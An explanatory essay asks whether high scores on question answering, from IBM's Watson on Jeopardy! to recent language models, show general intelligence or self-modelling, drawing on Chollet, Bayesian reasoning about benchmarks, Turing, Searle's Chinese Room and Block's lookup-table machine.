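# Does success at answering questions show general intelligence or self-modelling?

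## What does it mean to call a task narrow, a mind general, or a system self-modelling?

Question answering is a task in which a system receives a question and a person or program scores only its answer. AI researchers use it, along with games and examinations, to compare machines with one another and with people. When a machine does very well, many observers conclude that it is generally intelligent, that it could act on its own, or that it has some grasp of what it is. The issue arose when IBM's Watson won the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and it has returned with language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

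The latest claims of artificial general intelligence (AGI) concern GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, along with strong results in programming and other fields. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues more bluntly that people who make such announcements confuse high scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) with flexibility in the real world.

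Part of this dispute is about evidence and part is about words. People use one good score to support at least five different claims:

1. The system scored well on this test.
2. It would score well on new questions of the same kind.
3. It is competent across many kinds of task.
4. It can pursue goals.
5. It represents itself.

### What each claim needs

A score of 90 out of 100 on a chemistry exam shows that a program did well on that exam, but not whether it would do as well on next year's. To find out, we would need to test it on new questions that neither the program nor its builders have seen.

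In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) distinguishes situations that are new only to a system from those that are also new to its developer. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that could solve geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. A developer who knows the form of such puzzles can work out the solution in the abstract and write it into the code, and Chollet argues that the developer, not the program, has then solved the test.

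Even if the program passes many fresh chemistry papers, it may not be able to summarise a contract or plan a journey. Chollet uses "local generalization" for handling new cases of a known task, "broad generalization" for handling a whole category of tasks, including unforeseen situations, and "extreme generalization" for handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones. A system can be highly skilled with very little of any of these. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version, with 16 of the more than 100 characters, and when the public got access to it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

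Agency means choosing actions over many steps to reach a goal, and adjusting them to what happens. An exam offers little evidence of it, because a system's answer to question 4 doesn't change question 5. To test for agency, an evaluator has to put the system where its actions affect what happens next. ARC-AGI-3 does this with a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions.

A self-model is an internal representation of a system's own abilities, behaviour or current states that the system uses to produce its output. The last condition matters most, because a program that prints "I am a chemistry program" may only have that sentence stored. Self-models come in grades, some of them very modest. To find one, an evaluator would have to change something about the system and see whether its output changes to match. Correctly stating the boiling point of ethanol is not evidence of a self-model,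 because the answer is the same whichever system gives it.

Each claim on the list needs evidence that the one before it does not supply, but a later claim can be true of a system when an earlier one is not. A chess program has a limited sort of agency, since it picks moves over a whole game in order to win and adapts them to its opponent's replies, though it has no breadth.

Early users of the term AGI meant it to include self-understanding as well as general ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that the book that took the term as its title asked for "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" as well as the ability to solve varied problems and learn new ones. The paper, from Google DeepMind, keeps part of this requirement. Its ten cognitive faculties include metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and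 control of its own cognitive processes, and executive functions such as planning. It also finds large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition and learning, so some of the abilities that the strongest claims depend on are among the least tested.

### In what sense question answering is narrow

A task is bounded if its designers fix the inputs, permitted actions and scoring in advance, as in chess, a quiz or a multiple-choice exam. A bounded task can still cover very wide content, so the word "narrow" is ambiguous: it can mean that a task is bounded in form or that its content is limited.

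*Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) argues that question answering is a format for posing problems and should not count as a task or an ability in its own right. It gives four examples, which ask for the sum of two small numbers, the emotional tone of a sentence, the quickest way to a hospital, and the name of President Kennedy's killer. These have almost nothing in common except that they are questions. The paper also suggests checking whether a dataset requires a system to understand questions at all by replacing every question with an ID number. If the problem stays essentially the same, as it does when every question follows a template like "When was [person] born?", a system can memorise the templates without understanding the questions.

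So saying that a system is good at answering questions is hardly informative unless we specify which questions. A system that could answer any question would have enormous breadth of knowledge and reasoning, but it would not have shown how it behaves over a long series of actions, because the question-and-answer format doesn't allow for one.

### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge amount of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the words that came next.

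Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks predicting text is special, even though it looks like a task as specific as chess. According to George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting text well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, so mastering it opens up a much wider range of abilities.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If the tasks resemble exam problems, this training is in effect exam practice. OpenAI presents Astra as the product of years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as people intend).

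The public seldom sees a model without a harness, the software around it that supplies its inputs, memory and tools and carries out its actions. The harness can greatly affect performance. In tests described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Crediting the model itself with the higher score is a bit like deciding that a person has become more intelligent on being handed a calculator. Burnell and colleagues recognise this problem but still favour testing the whole system, because its parts are hard to separate and people will use the whole. That seems right for predicting performance, but it means that any claim that Astra is general needs to specify the harness.

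### Breadth of competence or speed of learning

General intelligence is competence across many kinds of task, including the ability to learn new ones. Researchers disagree about whether the breadth of competence or the ability to learn matters more.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general intelligence mostly by breadth. An AGI must match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, gives each a tenth of the total, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, the abilities closest to a school exam, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information from recent experience. The definition therefore includes some learning, but only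 as one of the ten abilities.

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) treats how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle as separate dimensions, depth and breadth. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser notes, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) report that this scheme classifies AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". They prefer to grade generality rather than call a system simply narrow or general, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their alternative, five levels based on the range of tasks a system has mastered.

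Judgements of generality based on breadth also depend on which tasks are counted. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, uses the standard of matching most human experts on most intellectual work that a person can do with a computer. This excludes physical work and most interaction between people. It concludes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this standard, because the model is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks.

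Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure must account for three things: priors (what the system has built in at the start), experience (how much practice it gets) and generalization difficulty (roughly, how far the test departs from the practice). If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks they didn't know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. In his formal version, an intelligent system uses feedback from training to write a "skill program", and the evaluator then freezes that program and tests it on new situations. A finished chess engine is a skill program, and the intelligence lies in whatever produced it, which for a hand-coded engine is the programmers.

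ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's paper, now defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The phrase "any skill" makes breadth part of the definition again, but it refers to the range of skills the system could learn.

A system can satisfy the breadth definition and fail the learning one. An example adapted from Chollet is a giant table that stores situations with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. He argues that with enough data, such a table could "solve" any video game. If it were filled for ten thousand different tasks, including exams, it would be competent across a huge range but would still need as much data for the next task as it did for the first.

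Real models have shown a milder version of this split. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 improved on many benchmarks but scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, where people can solve everything, according to ARC Prize figures reported in a personal blog post, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* (2026). Astra has since closed most or all of that gap, depending on the harness. Whether this means Astra learns efficiently depends on what counts as experience. It needed fewer moves within a game than the typical person on most levels, but counting from the start of pretraining, it had far more material to learn from than any human reader. Joscha Bach, one of the AGI pioneers whom Musser interviewed, objects to this reliance on data, saying that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet.

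Both definitions have been criticised. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions by performance can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while those by learning efficiency may measure only skill at one class of abstract puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as one sign of it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects humans as the standard for generality, arguing that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way. Chollet partly agrees, noting that people are very good at finding short routes through a small set of points but worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. He still uses humans as the standard because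 the tasks that matter to them are the only range anyone can yet assess.

### How a score counts as evidence

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far a test result should move an opinion. Write G for "the system is general". Then:

P(G | pass) = P(pass | G) × P(G) / [P(pass | G) × P(G) + P(pass | not G) × P(not G)]

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that before the test there is a 10% chance that the system is general, and that a general system would pass 95% of the time. The remaining quantity is the chance that a non-general system would pass.

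It is easiest to see with counts. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are general and 95 of those pass. If half of the other 900 also pass, there are 450 false alarms, and the chance that a passing system is general is 95 out of 545, or about 17%. If only 2% of them pass, there are 18 false alarms, and the chance is 95 out of 113, about 84%. The general systems performed identically in both cases. All of the difference comes from how easily a narrow system could get through. (These inputs are made up for illustration. Nobody has measured the real ones, which is a large part of why people can look at the same score and disagree.)

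Chollet makes the same point about chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it brilliantly must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things. People rarely master a skill through narrow abilities, but programmers found a way for machines to do so. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it could do nothing except play chess. This also partly answers the complaint that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. Once a plainly narrow program has passed a test, we know that narrow programs can pass it, so the test deserves less weight.

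Developers can raise the false-alarm rate without meaning to. In Chollet's terms, they can "buy" skill by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data, neither of which necessarily improves the system's ability to generalise. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend keeping test questions private from developers and having an independent party check both the tasks and the results.

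Running many tests helps less than one might hope. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that researchers commonly treat results across a battery of benchmarks as evidence for or against general intelligence. Suppose half of non-general systems would pass each of two tests. If a system passes both, the 10% rises to about 29%, but only if the tests are independent. If the same shortcut, such as having seen similar questions in training, gets a system through both, the second pass adds almost no evidence.

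The rule must also be applied separately to each claim. We can replace G with "the system has a self-model" and keep the starting probability of 10%. If systems without a self-model are just as likely to pass a chemistry exam as systems with one, then a pass leaves the probability at 10%, however hard the exam is.

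## What did Watson's win on Jeopardy! show?

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat the two most successful players in the history of *Jeopardy!*. Contestants on the show see a clue and race to press a buzzer for the chance to name what it describes. They win money for a right answer and lose money for a wrong one. The match ran over two games and three episodes, according to Information Today's *IBM's Watson Defeats Humans in Jeopardy! Battle* (2011), and the highest combined total won. Communications of the ACM's *Weighing Watson's Impact* gives the final scores as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, the show's biggest money winner.

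Watson is a useful case because its engineers published a detailed account of how it worked. We can see how a system without general intelligence won, whereas with most tests we have to guess how easily such a system could pass.

In *Building Watson* (2010), Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues describe the system a few months before the match. They estimated that to compete with champions, it would have to answer about 70% of clues in three seconds or less and get more than 80% of those answers right. IBM's previous question-answering system, which a four-person team had developed over six years, got 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues right after a month of adaptation. By 2010 Watson was attempting 70% of clues and getting about 85% of those right.

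The engineers measured this on clues they had held back from the system, more than 2,000 of them in the published results. These results are better evidence of Watson's ability than the televised match because, as Ferrucci and colleagues pointed out in advance, one or two games are too few to be statistically meaningful, and a couple of large bets can decide the winner. IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound and clues the host has to explain. Within those limits, the results on the held-back clues show that Watson could handle new questions of the same kind.

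### From clue to buzzer

Watson played without an internet connection. IBM's software, DeepQA, worked in stages to search and analyse a store of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. One clue in the paper is "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and the answer is Nixon.

The first stage is question analysis. DeepQA works out the grammar of the clue and looks for a word that indicates what type of thing the answer is. In a clue about chess that word might be "maneuver", but here it is only "He". DeepQA also finds the part of the clue that the answer would replace, so that it can substitute each possible answer and check the resulting statement, such as "Nixon was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". It can also split a two-part clue and look for an answer that fits both parts.

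Next, several search programs go through the store, and DeepQA extracts possible answers from the titles and passages they find. It collects several hundred because it can't recover a right answer that it misses at this stage, but most of them are wrong. A quick filter then cuts the number to about 100.

Most of the work is in scoring these candidates. DeepQA searches again with each candidate added to the words of the clue, and more than 50 separate components score the results. One passage it finds is "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A component that counts shared words gives Ford and Nixon almost the same score, since both names are in the sentence. So does one that looks for matching sequences, such as the date. But another component compares the grammatical structure of the passage with that of the clue. The clue asks who received a pardon, and Nixon is the object of "pardoned",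 so Nixon scores higher. Other components check places and dates. When a clue described someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Thoreau was one of the two leading candidates until a date check ruled him out, because he was born in 1817. (The answer was Cervantes.)

DeepQA then merges candidates that are different names for the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combines their scores. This step sometimes failed. A list of Watson's errors during the match in The New Atlantis (2011) includes a clue for which Watson's first choice was "Steve Wynn" and its second was "Stephen A. Wynn".

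Finally, DeepQA ranks the candidates and gives each a confidence, or estimated chance of being correct. It does this with a statistical model that the engineers trained on the system's results for old clues with known answers. The model learned which patterns of scores tended to go with right answers. Separate strategy software uses the confidence in the top answer and the state of the game to determine whether to buzz.

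This last step is worth a lot of money. Imagine two systems that would each get 40 out of 100 clues right if they answered all of them. One can tell perfectly which of its answers are right. If it attempts only the 50 clues it is most confident about, those include all 40 it would get right, so it gets 80% right. The other can't tell at all, so it gets 40% right however few it attempts. IBM tested a simple text-search system that was roughly like the second. It found a fair number of answers, but the scores it gave them were a poor guide to which ones were right.

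Some clues also require a bet, and the best bet depends on the chance of being right, the other players' scores and the money still to be won. IBM built statistical models of players and games for these decisions, and used reinforcement learning to improve the strategy. These methods gave Watson a limited kind of agency, like that of a chess program, because it adjusted its bets and its choice of clues to the score, but they did not help it understand the clues.

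Even within the game, Watson lacked information that any human contestant would have had. After the host rejected Jennings's answer, "the twenties", Watson buzzed in with "1920s". A reader of The New Atlantis pointed out that IBM had not supplied Watson with its opponents' answers.

### Toronto

Watson made its most famous mistake at the end of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city with one airport named after a Second World War hero and a smaller one named after a battle. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", while Jennings and Rutter both correctly wrote Chicago.

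The question marks indicated low confidence. *Watson's Mistakes* (2015), a blog post on the match, puts Watson's confidence at 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. On an ordinary clue Watson would almost certainly have stayed silent, as it did on another clue when its best answer had 37% confidence. But every contestant has to answer Final Jeopardy, the last clue of a game.

David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team, gave several reasons for the mistake. *Watson Still Can't Think*, by the philosophers Kelly and Dreyfus, reports one of them. In training, Watson had learned that a category's name is only a weak guide to the type of answer. For example, a clue under "U.S. Cities" might ask what waterway made Rochester, New York, grow, and the answer would be the Erie Canal. So Watson gave little weight to the fact that Toronto isn't a U.S. city. According to a reader's comment at The New Atlantis,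 IBM also claimed that Watson got the clue right when it was reworded to ask for "this US city". If so, the software could use the relevant fact but had given it too little weight.

Watson's bet of less than $1,000 can't have come from doubts about its answer, Toronto, because contestants place this bet after seeing the category but before seeing the clue. Watson also had little reason to risk much, since it was far ahead and finished the game with $35,734 to Rutter's $10,400 and Jennings's $4,800. Some viewers gave Watson credit for caution. In *Jeopardy / Watson Lecture at MIT*, a message to a mailing list, Sweetser (2011) called it "wise enough" to bet so little.

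### Was the confidence figure a self-model?

Watson's confidence figure is arguably a self-model in the sense defined earlier, because it estimates how likely Watson's answer is to be right and affects what Watson does. On a clue about the victims of a character in the Harry Potter books, Watson's first choice was Harry Potter, at 37%, ahead of the right answer, Voldemort, at 20%. Watson didn't buzz, and so avoided giving a wrong answer.

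If any representation of one's own reliability counts as a self-model, Watson had one, but it was about as thin as a self-model can be. The statistical model behind its confidence figure had learned a relation between patterns of scores and right answers, and that relation did not depend on whose answers they were. Engineers could have trained the same kind of model on a rival quiz system's records, and it would have estimated that system's reliability instead.

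The figures are also separate estimates for each answer. For a clue about listening in on private conversations, Watson gave "eavesdropper" 79% and "eavesdropping" 49%. These add up to 128%, but the total should not exceed 100% if only one answer can be right.

To test for a self-model by changing the system, suppose an engineer had switched off the component that compares grammatical structure. The scores would have changed, and the confidence figures with them. But the statistical model would have gone on weighing the remaining scores as it had learned to do when all the components were working. On the published design, nothing in it represented the fact that a component was missing, so the figures could have become badly wrong until the engineers retrained it. (Nobody seems to have published this experiment on Watson; it's an inference from how the parts fit together.)

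Watson had a useful estimate of its own reliability, and its strategy software also had the scores, including Watson's own. Neither represented what kind of system Watson was, how it reached its answers or why it failed on some clues. A system can therefore estimate its own reliability usefully while representing almost nothing else about itself.

### What people inferred in 2011

Some observers drew large conclusions from Watson's win. Cooper wrote in the Yale Law Journal article *Judges in Jeopardy!* that Watson's success showed "great strides in emulating how humans think". Richard Doherty, a technology consultant quoted in Communications of the ACM, called it the most significant breakthrough of the century. IBM's engineers were more modest. Ferrucci said the breakthrough was in how the team had combined existing fields of research, and that "we have only scratched the surface" of understanding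 language.

The philosopher John Searle replied in the Wall Street Journal under the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". The blog post *Just FYI* quotes much of his article. In his Chinese Room argument, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following an instruction book. Searle applied this argument to Watson and concluded that the symbols it handled were meaningless to it. He said the same of every digital computer, so he would have reached the same conclusion if Watson had answered every clue perfectly, or had lost.

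*Watson's Mistakes* answers Searle by supposing that, after the match, the producers had revealed that Jennings was a robot running Watson's software. Searle would have to say that this contestant had understood nothing, however human it had seemed. The post argues that we could then never tell from behaviour that other people understand anything either. This is a version of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* calls the other minds reply. I think it works against anyone who says that behaviour can never be evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that Watson's behaviour was good evidence. Watson answered short factual clues, while we credit other people with understanding because their behaviour is far more varied and they are built like us.

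The post also argues that Watson's mistakes don't set it apart from people. It discusses three mistakes, and the human contestants also failed on two of those questions. That is a fair warning against reading too much into one silly answer, but it doesn't explain why Watson answered "Toronto" to a question both people got right.

The literary scholar Stanley Fish also denied that Watson came anywhere near everyday human thought. His New York Times column relied on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s. The blog post *What Computers Can't Do* (2011) quotes the central claim Fish took from Dreyfus, that a computer "is not in a situation" and has to build up piece by piece the sense of context that people start with.

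When the newspaper invited Dreyfus to comment, he and Sean Dorrance Kelly conceded more than Fish had. They agreed that the old arguments, aimed at programs that followed hand-written rules, no longer applied to current AI, and that Watson's statistical learning was a big advance. Their new argument is that Watson can't judge relevance. People see at once that the mismatch between category and answer doesn't matter for the Erie Canal but rules out Toronto. Watson could go only by how often such mismatches had occurred in past clues, and frequency, they say, "is simply no guide to relevance". They think people can judge relevance because things matter to them, while nothing matters to a computer.

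The first half of this diagnoses the error well, but the second half seems much weaker to me. The clue's wording makes clear that the answer must be a city, because canals don't have airports, and a system could learn to use such cues without caring about anything. If IBM was right that a small change of wording fixed the problem, then Watson's answer of Toronto shows a limit of its training and is little evidence of what computers in general can do.

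Jennings's comments support both sides. In an article for Slate, he wrote that Watson's techniques "sounded just like mine": find the key words, search memory for associations, check them against the context, and buzz if sure enough. But Kelly and Dreyfus quote him as saying that the similarity is an illusion, and that the machine is doing something different "that looks the same on the surface".

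AI researchers mostly argued about how new the methods were. Lillian Lee of Cornell University told Communications of the ACM that Watson was an extraordinary achievement. She said the complaint that IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, was just brute force did not apply to Watson, which used machine learning at several crucial points. The New Atlantis called Watson search-engine technology with some language processing added. It said two well-known researchers, Ben Goertzel and Stephen Wolfram, shared its view that Watson mainly applied existing techniques to a new problem. Big Think's *I.B.M.'s Watson Not So Impressive* reported that for many of the clues Watson got right, a plain Google search of Wikipedia returned the correct answer first.

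That comparison is informative, but it understates the task. A person who types a clue into Google still has to read the results, pick out the answer and decide whether to trust it, which DeepQA's scoring and confidence stages are designed to do. Ferrucci and colleagues found about 2,500 types of answer in a sample of 20,000 clues, and Watson could get the answer directly from a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

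Before the match, Henry Lieberman of MIT wrote in MIT Technology Review's *A Worthwhile Contest for Artificial Intelligence* (2011) that winning a contest is not in itself a scientific achievement, because special tricks can win contests. He said scientists should judge the principles and techniques used, and so would have to wait for the details.

*Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI researchers of earlier decades would have expected a *Jeopardy!* champion to need general intelligence, which Watson didn't have. The post names no such researchers, but the IBM team described the quiz as "a task thought to require high levels of human intelligence". Watson's win should have lowered confidence in quizzes as a test of general intelligence, as with chess after Deep Blue. The author also suspected that a narrow system tuned for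 the purpose might even pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation.

### Taking Watson to other tasks

IBM hoped DeepQA would be useful well beyond television, and before the match it tested the system on factual questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which are simpler in style than those on *Jeopardy!*. In 2008, DeepQA got about 35% of them right without any changes. Engineers then spent a few weeks adding components from older TREC systems and retraining the ranking on TREC questions, and accuracy rose above 60%. When they repeated the experiment in 2010, accuracy was 51% before adaptation and 67% after.

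The 51% is impressive, since two older systems built for TREC had scored below 50%. Watson therefore had some competence beyond the quiz it was built for, but only on another set of short factual questions. The further improvement came from developers who knew the new task and changed the system to suit it, so in Chollet's terms they did part of the generalising.

Medicine was a much bigger step. In 2011 IBM was working with Nuance Communications on a version of Watson to help doctors and nurses find information in textbooks, earlier cases and journals, and the partners expected products within two years. In *Final Jeopardy*, a talk based on his book about Watson, Baker predicted that within a year or two such machines would be much smarter and "crashing into the workplace".

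Progress was much slower. The best-known project, a system to advise on cancer treatment for the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, cost the hospital about $62 million and had stalled by the end of 2016 without going into routine use. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business to an investment firm, Francisco Partners.

This record is strong evidence against the forecasts of 2011, but it is a poor test of the machine that played *Jeopardy!*. IBM used the Watson name for various later products, and recommending a treatment is a different task from naming the person or place that a clue describes. The confidence model needed thousands of old clues with agreed answers, but cancer specialists may disagree about the right treatment, and it can take years to find out who was right. Such projects can also fail because of cost, contracts or incompatible hospital records,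 however good the software is.

In 2011, Ferrucci told Communications of the ACM that for the approach to extend beyond one domain, the system would have to learn from its own failures and from its users. The Watson that won on Jeopardy! relied on its engineers for most of that learning.

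## Could good answers ever be proof of intelligence?

On *Jeopardy!* a contestant gives one answer to each clue and the game moves on, so nobody could ask Watson why it had answered "Toronto". About sixty years earlier, Alan Turing had proposed judging machines by conversation, in which a questioner can follow up on any answer.

### Turing's case for conversation

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In what people now call the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

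Typing hides the players' looks and voices but leaves the interrogator free to ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. (His imaginary witness takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and is out by 100, which may or may not be deliberate. Turing did expect a machine to fake mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away.)

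Turing admitted that the imitation game puts machines at a disadvantage, because they might think very differently from people and lose for that reason. But he thought this objection would not matter if a machine played well. So he treated success as good grounds for saying that a machine thinks, while failure might show very little.

The objection Turing took most trouble over came from Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine. By the same reasoning, each of us would have to doubt that anyone else thinks. Instead we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

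Turing also pointed out that examiners already use a two-player version of his game, the oral exam, to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a student who has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The student replies that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the student says the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could sustain such answers "an easy contrivance", a phrase he took to cover tricks like playing a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

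The comparison with other people proves less than Turing wanted, for the same reason as in Watson's case. The oral exam is harder to dismiss, because a student who has memorised some notes on a sonnet may be able to answer one question about it, but probably not five that each depend on the previous answer.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle denied that any conversation could show that a computer understands. His target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although this isn't in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer, using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

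Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing a computer program's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch to symbols in another by shape alone. He follows the rules and passes Chinese symbols back out. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he passes out are answers. Once he has had practice and the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the program has nothing that he doesn't have, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand either, and that running a program is never enough for understanding.

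The best-known response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do all the steps in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

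A defender might say that some subsystem in the man's head understands Chinese. Searle answers that the English-speaking part of the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle comes after another. He also accuses his opponents of begging the question, because their only reason to credit the subsystem with understanding is that it passes the Turing test, and whether passing is enough is the point in dispute.

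John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, replied the same year in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy contends that Jekyll does, provided it meets certain other conditions for understanding.

This seems to expose a gap in Searle's rejoinder, because a process that runs in someone's head can have abilities that the person lacks in any ordinary sense. A man who followed a chess program's instructions, with the moves coded as numbers, might beat a grandmaster without knowing he was playing chess. But a gap in the argument against Jekyll isn't evidence that Jekyll understands, and the difficulty lies in the "other conditions".

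Searle's argument has less bearing on general intelligence than its fame suggests. He assumes perfect answers and asks whether anything is still missing. Because the argument applies equally to every program, Watson included, we can't use it to tell a narrow system from a general one.

### A machine with every reply written down

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) offers a counterexample to the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. The definition covers any series of remarks so that a machine can't qualify through luck or because the judge asked dull questions.

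A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though vast. Block imagines a large, clever team with a very large grant listing every conversation in which one speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

The machine itself is very simple. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

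This machine would pass the test whatever the judge typed, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because one of the programmers thought of it. In effect, it works like the recorded sonnet that Turing dismissed, but with recorded answers for every possible oral exam.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, though an intelligent machine needn't work like a human brain. If we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent on learning that their minds worked on quite different principles from ours. His conclusion requires only that one way of producing sensible replies, reading them off a list, doesn't count as intelligent.

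He also considers the objection that, by this reasoning, any program's intelligence would belong to its programmers. He answers that if people built a machine that could learn and solve problems, the intelligence would be the machine's own, just as ours is our own however much our parents did to produce it. The list machine is more like a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant play is no evidence of his own ability.

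### How big the table would have to be

A language model could plausibly pass a multiple-choice exam by looking up memorised answers. Recording which of four options is right takes two bits, so an answer key to 1,000 such questions takes 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is enough room for three billion of these keys. So we can't use a model's size to rule out that it has memorised an exam.

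Conversation is different because the possibilities multiply with each word. Suppose ten words could sensibly come next at any point. Then there are 100 possible two-word openings and 10^1000 possible conversations of 1,000 words, which take about seven minutes to speak. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole conversation, there would only be enough atoms to store every conversation of about 80 words.

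Block describes a smaller version of the machine, in which the programmers write just one reply to each thing the judge might say. The size of the table then depends only on what the judge might say. If the judge types half of the 1,000 words, the table needs around 10^500 entries, which is still 10^420 for every atom in the universe.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, defends Turing by appealing to physical limits. He grants Block's point that a lookup machine is conceivable, so passing the test doesn't logically prove that a machine is intelligent. But a real machine has to fit inside the universe, and Shieber estimated that even a lookup table as big as the universe would cover less than a minute of conversation. So a real machine that can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge brings up must be using something other than a table.

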